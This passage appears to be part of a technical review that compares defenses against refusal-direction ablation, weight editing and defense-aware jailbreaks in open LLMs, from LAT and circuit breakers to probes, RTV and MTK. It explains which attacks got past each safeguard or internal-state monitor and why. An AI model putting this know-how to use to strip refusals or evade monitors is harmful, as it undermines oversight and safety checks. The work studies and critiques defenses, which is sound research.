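LAT trains a model to behave safely while its hidden states are under attack, so it might help here. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* on three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: one with only Meta's ordinary safety training, one with further adversarial training on its input vectors, and one with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer. They computed refusal directions at layer 14 from 100 pairs of instructions, removed them at every layer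 and counted how many of 520 test requests each model still refused, so higher figures are better for the defender.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | Own direction removed | Ordinary model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training on input vectors | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

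When the attacker used each model's own direction, the LAT model refused least often, though its gap from the ordinary model could be due to chance. The LAT model did better against the direction taken from the ordinary model. LAT would therefore look more robust to an attacker who reused that direction than to one who computed a new direction on the LAT model.

Abbas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which LAT protects against known directions but is more vulnerable to its own. The table can also be read more favorably to LAT, because the LAT model's direction reduced refusals the most in every version, and an attacker may use whichever direction works best. Under that direction, the LAT model still refused most often, at 16.9%, followed by input-vector training at 13.7% and ordinary training at 10.8%. The 38.1% refusal rate for input-vector training mostly reflects a poor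 estimate of the direction, because the better estimate from the LAT model cut it to 13.7%. To use that estimate, an attacker would first have to train or obtain a LAT version of the same model.

To find out why the LAT direction works so well, the researchers took each pair of instructions and subtracted the harmless instruction's activation from the harmful one's. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. If all the differences were parallel, one direction would account for all the variation. In the LAT model, the first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the ordinary model and 49% after input-vector training.

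Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made refusal more compact and so easier to capture with a single vector, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more directions. Greater compactness can't be the whole explanation, because the first direction's share rose only from 49% to 54%, while the second's rose from 5% to 20%. The attack removes only one direction, although that direction is an average difference and may combine parts of both.

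The experiment covers one old model and one setting of untargeted LAT, not the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues applied to Llama-3. It also counts refusals, but an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. Other kinds of training may have the opposite effect. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make ablation less effective.

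### One round of removal, then eight

Muhamed and colleagues tested ablation against several representation-level defenses, using released versions of Llama-3-8B. They estimated a refusal direction for each of the 32 layers from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then removed all 32 at once. This standard attack succeeded on 85.1% of requests to the undefended model. The success rate was 1.1% against circuit breakers (RR), 4.4% against ReFAT, 4.8% against RepBend and 6.8% against LAT.

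The attacker then repeats the estimate over several rounds. In each round, the attacker runs the model with all earlier removals in place, computes a new average difference at every layer, and subtracts any part that lies along directions already removed. The attacker adds what is left to the list of directions and removes them all together.

Estimating the refusal direction a second time can reveal a new direction because the first estimate came from the unmodified model. Suppose the average difference in layer 20 activations between harmful and harmless prompts is (4, 0), so the attacker removes the direction (1, 0). The attacker has also changed the earlier layers, so layer 20 now receives different input, and the difference there may have become (1, 2). Removing (1, 0) from this leaves (0, 2), which still separates harmful from harmless requests. In the second round, the attacker finds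 the direction (0, 1) and removes it too.

Refusal may also have several components from the start. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or ability. Ablation left other components of refusal in place.

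With up to eight rounds, the attack did far better against every defended model tested. The test did not include LAT. The table gives each model's worst round and its score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, which scores answers from 1 to 10. Muhamed and colleagues also define a capability-constrained success rate, which counts only attacks that leave the model's quality above a threshold. The last column applies this measure to their results with a threshold of 7.

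| Llama-3-8B model | Highest success rate | MT-Bench before attack | MT-Bench in that round | Highest rate with MT-Bench of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73% (round 1) | 7.89 | 7.47 | 73% |
| RR | 75% (round 3) | 7.73 | 7.11 | 75% |
| RepBend | 58% (round 7) | 7.69 | 6.62 | 43% |
| ReFAT | 60% (round 7) | 7.37 | 3.46 | 0% |

A round takes about two minutes on one high-end GPU. RR therefore added about four minutes to the attack, which slightly lowered the model's answer quality. The attack on RepBend took longer and lowered the model's MT-Bench score by more than a point. The attack on ReFAT made the model comply more often but left it bad at answering any question.

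The low success rates under standard ablation are at least partly due to the attack damaging the model. After the first round, MT-Bench quality scores had fallen to 5.40 for RR, 4.00 for RepBend and 2.46 for ReFAT. The defense still achieved something, because a broken model is no use to an attacker. But RR's quality score recovered to 7.19 in the second round, and the attack's success rate against it rose from 0% to 32%, then to 75% in the third round. It is unclear why quality improved as the attacker removed more.

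RR's 75% may be too high. LlamaGuard-2 alone scored these rounds, whereas the standard results average three judges. Before any attack, LlamaGuard-2 marked 32% of the RR model's replies as harmful, compared with 2% for the undefended model. Zou and colleagues measured 1.2% for RR on plain requests, so LlamaGuard-2 may be classifying incoherent replies as harmful. MT-Bench is also noisy, since RepBend scored higher after two rounds of attack (8.29) than before any attack.

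### Automated weight editing

Heretic is a free program that automates abliteration. It tries many edits, varying their direction and strength, to find those that reduce refusals while changing the model's behavior on harmless prompts as little as possible. Muhamed and colleagues ran 200 trials against each model, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and reported the trial with the highest success rate.

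| Llama-3-8B model | Standard ablation | Heretic, best of 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| RR | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% |

LAT and ReFAT resisted standard ablation but gave almost no protection against Heretic. ReFAT's failure is more surprising because its training repeatedly removes a refusal direction. A likely reason Heretic succeeded is that its search avoids edits that damage the model, whereas standard ablation removes every direction at full strength. This explanation fits the earlier test by Yu and colleagues, in which a gentler ablation succeeded almost as often against the released LAT model as against the undefended one.

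RepBend resisted Heretic best, and RR also cut Heretic's success rate by almost three quarters. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training entangles refusal with many other parameters, so a simple edit can't isolate it. That may be true of RepBend, but LAT and ReFAT are also trained defenses, so training alone doesn't explain RepBend's resistance. Heretic's success rate against the triplet-loss model was zero, but the edit it selected had degraded the model's output, so this result is weak evidence of robustness.

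The LAT model also over-refuses, answering only 20.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. This should make it hard to exploit, but Heretic restored compliance almost completely. Yu and colleagues, however, reported that the released LAT model answered 98.0% of a 100-prompt sample from XSTest. They used three judges trained to assess harmful output, while Muhamed and colleagues used GPT-4o and counted partial refusals as refusals. These differences might explain some of the gap, but it is too large to treat either figure as settled.

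### A decoy for the attacker

Muhamed and colleagues propose Decoy Direction Optimization, a defense meant to make the attacker remove the wrong direction. It repurposes a few neurons that contribute little to the model to respond to the refusal signal. On a harmful request, these neurons add a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction.

Suppose the harmful and harmless averages originally differ by (2, 0). If the decoy adds 10 to the second number on harmful requests, the difference becomes (2, 10). Its cosine with the true refusal direction is 2/√104, or about 0.2, so the attacker's estimate points mostly along the decoy.

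Placing a decoy at right angles isn't enough, since randomly chosen decoys only reduced the success rate of standard ablation on Llama-3 from 85.1% to 72.3%. The full method simulates an attacker who estimates a direction on the defended model and removes it, and optimizes the decoys so that this removal changes the model's output as little as possible. This reduced the success rate to 1.8%. One run takes about two minutes, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defenses, because the method edits only some neurons and leaves the other weights fixed.

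A single decoy mostly protects against an attacker who removes a single direction. When the attacker removed the 16 strongest directions at once, the success rate rose from 4% to 39%, and with 32 it reached 79%, about the same as for the undefended model. The researchers therefore built a version with eight groups of neurons that respond to slightly different signals. When the attacker estimated the direction repeatedly, the success rate against this version peaked at 65% in the fifth round, by which point the model's MT-Bench score had fallen from 7.67 to 6.17. In rounds where the model scored 7 or more, the highest success rate was 28%, compared with 43% for RepBend. Against a separately tuned variant, the attack reached 75% in the eighth round, but the model's MT-Bench score had dropped to 2.95. Heretic succeeded against the single-decoy version 18.0% of the time.

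The attacker in these tests knows that the defender used decoys and can look for the altered neurons. Muhamed and colleagues tried three ways to find and disable these neurons before ablation, and the success rate never exceeded 17%. They acknowledge that the altered neurons have an unusual ratio between two sets of weights, which a detector could look for. They propose a way to hide the ratio but didn't use it in the models they tested.

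They also assume the attacker lacks the original model and does not retrain the defended one. The first assumption is reasonable when a developer releases only a defended version, but not for Llama-3, because anyone can download the ordinary model and ablate its refusal direction instead. If the original model is already public, the decoy mainly prevents people from removing refusals from a particular defended copy.

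### Other models and the problem of tuning

Results on other models vary so much that a defense's rating depends on which model the tester picks. The table gives the success rate of standard ablation in percent.

| Model | Undefended | RR | RepBend | LAT | ReFAT | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
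| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 35.2 | 81.0 | 4.2 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 | 65.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 77.6 | 24.8 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Some of the zeros do not mean the defense worked. The RR version of Yi-1.5 gave harmful answers to 50.3% of plain requests, nearly twice the undefended model's 27.0%, so an attacker would skip the ablation. The LAT version of Yi-1.5 scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible score, and answered almost no harmless requests. The LAT version of Qwen3 did nearly as badly.

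Those failures may have more to do with how the researchers trained the defenses than with the methods themselves. Muhamed and colleagues used models that others had released for Llama-3, but had to train RR, RepBend, LAT and ReFAT themselves for the other five models. They tried three to five configurations per defense and model, compared with 30 trials for the decoy. For each rival defense, they kept the configuration with the lowest attack success rate under ablation, a rule that can favor a broken model. For the decoy, they tried to exclude versions that answered far fewer harmless requests.

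Muhamed and colleagues also departed from the original RR recipe by applying the rerouting loss in roughly the last 30% to 50% of the layers, whereas Zou and colleagues had applied it at layers 10 and 20 of a 32-layer model. Qwen3's 77.6% is therefore a result for one version of RR, and another version might do better.

People who invent a method may tune it better than its rivals without acting in bad faith. They know which settings matter and will keep adjusting it when it fails, but they have less experience with a competitor's method and less reason to persist. Muhamed and colleagues made some effort to be fair by doubling the training time for the weakest rival models and asking Claude Opus 4.6 to suggest other settings, none of which beat the best they had found. They also report that RepBend outperformed the decoy against Heretic and in worst-case success over eight rounds.

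Direct evidence of how much tuning can matter comes from another rival defense. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained RR, LAT, ReFAT and other defenses on eight models with each method's default settings. They combined the results into a score:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Harm here is the average over five attacks, four of which edit the weights. Every quantity in the first two factors runs from 0 to 1. Because the score uses the lowest of the three quality measures, a defense can't make up for incoherent answers by refusing few harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, RR had an average harm of 0.517 and a lowest quality measure of 0.95, so it scored 0.483 × 0.95, or 0.459. The undefended model scored 0.471. Under ordinary ablation, the two were almost equally harmful, at 0.797 and 0.801.

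Brugere and colleagues then trained 100 versions of each defense except LAT and one other, using an automated search to choose the settings. This tuning alone raised RR's score to 0.763, the best of any competitor, although RR had looked useless on this model with default settings.

The results with default settings partly agree with those of Muhamed and colleagues. In both studies, RR helped greatly on a Llama model and noticeably on Mistral-7B, but hardly at all on Gemma-2 and Qwen3 models. RR may be harder to apply to those two families, or its default settings may suit them poorly. The search on Qwen2.5-7B makes the second explanation more plausible, but nobody appears to have run a similar search on Gemma-2 or Qwen3.

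INSEP itself scored 0.864 on Qwen2.5-7B with default settings. Whereas the decoy adds a false signal, INSEP trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, while extra loss terms preserve its refusals and ordinary answers. It measures the remaining separation as

d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If harmful requests average 5 along the direction and harmless ones average 1, each with a variance of 2, then d is (5 − 1)²/(2 + 2) = 4. If training moves the averages to 3.5 and 2.5, d falls to 0.25, and the attacker's estimate captures much less of the difference between the groups.

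INSEP's results need the same caution as the decoy's. Brugere and colleagues chose its training data by comparing options across the models, while its competitors' defaults came from work on other models. They could not test the decoy defense, which appeared after their evaluation, and they did not test an attacker who keeps optimizing the direction on the defended model. Since repeated estimation raised the attack success rate against RR on Llama-3 from 0% to 75% in three rounds, INSEP's harm scores may not stay low against such an attacker.

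## Defenses tested by authors who let the attacker know the design

Some defenses read a model's activations while it runs, without changing its trained weights. They then either block a suspicious request or answer, or correct the activations before the model continues. An attacker who knows about such a defense has to get a harmful answer without triggering it, so the most informative tests are those where the attacker tries to achieve both goals.

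### Probes that stop an answer

Zou and colleagues tested a defense of this kind alongside circuit breakers. They trained a harmfulness probe on the same data as RR, as Bullwinkel and colleagues later did, and ran it on every token of the model's answer. If the probe flags even one token, the system stops the answer and shows a refusal instead.

The linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and compares the sum with a threshold. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network. For a fair comparison with RR, the researchers chose thresholds at which the probes interrupted about as many ordinary conversations as the RR model refused (3.6% against 3.4% on Mistral, and 6.2% for both on Llama-3). The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks, TAP-Transfer, GCG and the embedding-space attack.

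| Defense | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Linear probe | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Nonlinear probe | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| RR | 11.2 | 3.1 |

The nonlinear probe came close to RR, and did slightly better against the embedding-space attack on Mistral (13.0% versus 15.7%). But that was the weak version of the attack, which Schwinn and Geisler later improved. Zou and colleagues state that the attacker did not know about the probe and did not optimize against it. The averages of 14.3% and 6.8% therefore measure how often attacks aimed only at the model happened to get past the probe too. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) found that attackers who optimized against monitors of internal states could defeat a wide range of them.

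Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so it takes very little extra compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes performed about as well as a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. However, the researchers say that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They treat probes as an inexpensive way to catch many of the people who don't try to avoid detection.

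*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests of a probe that reads the start of the model's answer against four attack strategies that take the defense into account. On a Llama model, two of the strategies never succeeded. A third, which picked whichever of 21 attack variants had the lowest probe score, succeeded 30% of the time. That is a very small search, so an attacker who tried more variants would probably do better. The fourth also never succeeded, but in that test the probe blocked every harmless answer too, so it was not telling attacks apart from harmless answers. On Mistral, the probe flagged none of the adapted attacks, and one strategy succeeded 52.5% of the time.

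### From JBShield to Representation Trajectory Verification

JBShield looks for two concepts in a prompt's activations, one associated with toxic requests and the other with jailbreaks, and flags the prompt only if it finds both. *JBShield* (2025) adapted three attack methods to the defense and tested 50 prompts per model. One method succeeded 18% of the time on Vicuna-7B, but none succeeded on Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) also used an attack designed with knowledge of the defense, which succeeded up to 53.4% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

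The 53.4% appears to be 47 of the 88 prompts for which the search finished, out of the 100 Derya and Sunar started with. When JBShield also corrected the activations, the rate was 30.7%. The gap between the two teams' results is still surprising, because both let the attacker know the design and adapted GCG to it. Chance can explain only a little of the gap. If the true success rate were 6%, a test of 50 prompts would still find no successes about 5% of the time.

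Derya and Sunar propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). JBShield reads each concept at one layer and only at the last token. RTV measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens. These 15 similarities form the prompt's fingerprint, f. RTV compares the fingerprint with those of 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

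d(f) = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Here μ is the average fingerprint of a group and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose a fingerprint has only two numbers, and among harmless prompts both average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. They tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The fingerprints (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second has a larger Mahalanobis distance, about 3.2 compared with 1.1, because a harmless prompt rarely has one number above average and the other below.

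RTV calculates the prompt's distance to each group and uses the smaller distance as its score. It flags the prompt if this score is higher than 95% of the scores in the calibration data. RTV is designed to detect prompts that resemble neither group, and it needs no examples of jailbreaks. A plainly harmful request can pass because it resembles other harmful requests, but the model should refuse it without RTV's help.

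At this threshold, RTV flagged all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had produced to attack JBShield. It did worse against some standard attacks. It caught 72% of AutoDAN's prompts and 58% of PAIR's, while JBShield, which learns from examples of each attack type, caught 97% and 77%. The fingerprints of PAIR's prompts lie close to those of harmless ones. An attacker could get about four in ten PAIR prompts past RTV without knowing about it, although some of those prompts would not get a harmful answer.

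In the defense-aware test, the attacker had the model's weights, the definition of the fingerprint, the calibration statistics and the threshold. Derya and Sunar tried two adapted versions of GCG on 100 prompts each, with up to 600 search steps per prompt. One version succeeded 4% of the time. The better one succeeded 7% of the time and took an average of 514.5 steps per prompt, 13 times the 39.6 steps of the attack on JBShield.

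This multiple mostly reflects failed searches. Successful searches took 181 steps on average, while most of the others ran to or near the limit. The 39.6-step average also seems to leave out the 12 prompts for which the attack on JBShield never finished. If those searches ran for 600 steps each, including them would raise the average to about 107 and reduce the multiple to about 5. The number of steps per success is a better guide for an attacker. Under the same assumption, it was about 230 against JBShield and 7,350 against RTV, roughly 30 times as many.

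Derya and Sunar attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. The attacker must suppress refusal to get an answer, which they say pushes the activations away from the refusal direction at layer 18. But avoiding detection means reproducing a harmless fingerprint, which requires a positive similarity with that same direction. They conclude that an attacker can do both only for the few requests that already resemble harmless ones.

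Their measurements don't fit this argument well. At layer 18, harmless prompts had positive similarities, plainly harmful ones had negative similarities, and the prompts that broke JBShield had similarities near zero. Moving a harmful request toward the harmless side therefore seems to help it both escape detection and get an answer, at least at that layer. If these aims conflicted, some prompts that escaped detection should have failed to get an answer, but all 11 that escaped also produced a jailbreak.

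The attack may also have been faulty. One term in its loss is meant to pull a prompt toward the harmless group, but as printed, the term shrinks as the prompt moves away from that group, so minimizing it would make detection more likely. This could be a misprint. However, when the researchers tried five weights for the term on 20 prompts, the smallest worked best, as expected if the term were hurting the attack. A real conflict between the attack's aims could produce the same pattern, so only a new test can show which explanation is right.

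RTV may still be harder to evade than JBShield because the attacker has to control 15 numbers at once, and a change at one layer doesn't carry over neatly to the next. The prompts that broke JBShield had similarities near zero at layer 18, but by layer 32 they had moved back toward the harmful group. This doesn't rule out a successful attack. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama-3-8B and left attacks on the input vectors to future work.

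### Removing the shift that an image causes

Vision-language models sometimes refuse a harmful request in text but answer it when an image accompanies it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that these models still recognize the harm but that the image moves their activations into a state where they don't refuse. Their defense, JRS-Rem, tries to undo that movement. It first measures the shift the image causes in the last token's activation:

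Δh = h(image and text) − h(text alone)

The researchers also compute a jailbreak direction, d, a unit vector pointing from the average activation of 50 refused requests to the average of 50 that the model answered. The shift's component along d is s = Δh · d. If s is more than 0.2 times the length of Δh, the defense subtracts s × d from the activation before the model begins its answer.

Suppose the image shifts the activation by (3, 4) and the jailbreak direction is (1, 0). Then s is 3, the shift has length 5 and s divided by the length is 0.6, so the defense subtracts (3, 0). The remaining shift of (0, 4) may carry information about what the image shows. On the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction didn't change the scores on two tests of ordinary ability and lowered the score on a third test from 32.1 to 31.6.

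Wei and colleagues tested one type of defense-aware attack on one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 100 examples from HADES, a collection of harmful requests paired with images. Each request was openly harmful, and its image combined a generated picture with a written harmful keyword. The attack replaced the top quarter of every image with the same patch, which the researchers optimized for 3,000 steps to make the model begin its answer compliantly. The aware attacker had full access to the defended model and knew the directions, the threshold and the correction rule. The researchers tried three weights for the goal of staying below the threshold.

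| Attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaware attacker, no defense | 79% |
| Unaware attacker, JRS-Rem | 12% |
| Aware attacker, JRS-Rem, low weight on evasion | 14% |
| Aware attacker, JRS-Rem, medium weight | 6% |
| Aware attacker, JRS-Rem, high weight | 12% |

Attackers who knew the defense succeeded on at most two more requests in 100 than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers optimized and scored each patch on the same 100 examples, which favors the attacker and makes the low success rates somewhat more reassuring. But using a single patch for all images restricts the attacker much more than using a separate patch for each one.

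It is also unclear whether the patches had any effect. In the main experiments, the same model gave harmful answers to 84.9% of HADES requests with this kind of image and no patch, and JRS-Rem reduced this to 12.4%. The rates with patches are about the same or lower. A patch had little room to raise the already high rate on the undefended model, but it had plenty of room to raise the rate on the defended model. One check would be to run the attack on a model that usually refuses, such as Qwen3-VL-8B. It gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of these requests, so a working patch should visibly raise that figure.

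JRS-Rem corrects only shifts caused by images, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address text-only jailbreaks. An attacker who knows the design could therefore switch to text alone.

### How much a designer's own attack can establish

Designers have little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in their own defenses, so their successful attacks are strong evidence. This makes the 30% success rate against the response-time probe credible. A designer's failed attack is much weaker evidence that a defense is robust. It rules out some easy attacks, which designers are well placed to try before anyone relies on the defense. But a designer whose attack fails can publish that result and may stop looking, while an outsider has a reason to continue. Most of the image-classifier defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had survived their designers' adaptive attacks.

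No outside team appears to have published a retest of RTV or JRS-Rem that uses knowledge of the defense. The highest measured attack success rates, 7% against RTV and 14% against JRS-Rem, are therefore best read as minimums for what an informed attacker could achieve in the same settings. Both original tests relied on gradient searches with fixed limits, and neither paper reports using human red teamers or an attacking model trained against the defense, which were among the most effective ways to break circuit breakers.

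Another detector allows a more direct comparison, because its designers also attacked their competitors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, adapted GCG to four existing detectors that read internal states and to their own, MTK. They counted an attack as successful only if it both jailbroke the model and escaped detection:

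evading success rate = ASR × (1 − detection rate)

On Llama-2, for example, the attack on MTK jailbroke the model 72% of the time, and MTK detected 76% of the prompts. Multiplying the jailbreak rate by the share of prompts MTK missed gives 0.72 × 0.24, or about 17%. The table shows this percentage for each detector.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 78 | 90 |
| SaP | 62 | 92 |
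| HSF | 48 | 90 |
| GradSafe | 50 | 81 |
| MTK | 17 | 13 |

The results are strong evidence that the four older detectors fail against an informed attacker. MTK's own result is harder to interpret. At each layer, MTK sorts 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. It then looks for an unusual sequence of ranks across the layers. Ranks change in jumps, so they provide no gradient, and the attacker had to optimize an approximation instead. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage of MTK, but a missing gradient can also keep a tester from finding weaknesses, as it did for the image classifier that kept only the largest values in each layer.

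Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, re-tested MTK with published jailbreak prompts that were not adapted to the detector. A threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a curated collection flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. When they reset the threshold using real users' prompts, MTK flagged only 0.2% of prompts from the SAA attack on Llama-3. Those prompts all shared one underlying request, but the detection rate was still just 0.7% with 850 different requests.

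These figures count undetected prompts whether or not the model gave a harmful answer, so they can't be compared directly with the 17% and 13% above. Tehabsim and colleagues also read 40 answers that the HarmBench judge had marked harmful and found actionable harmful information in only three. Still, their test exposed a gap that the designers' adaptive attack had missed because it was based only on GCG.

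MTK's weakness against SAA was hard to fix without making it worse at detecting other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's harmful reference prompts with ones resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other attacks from 47.2% to 9.5%.
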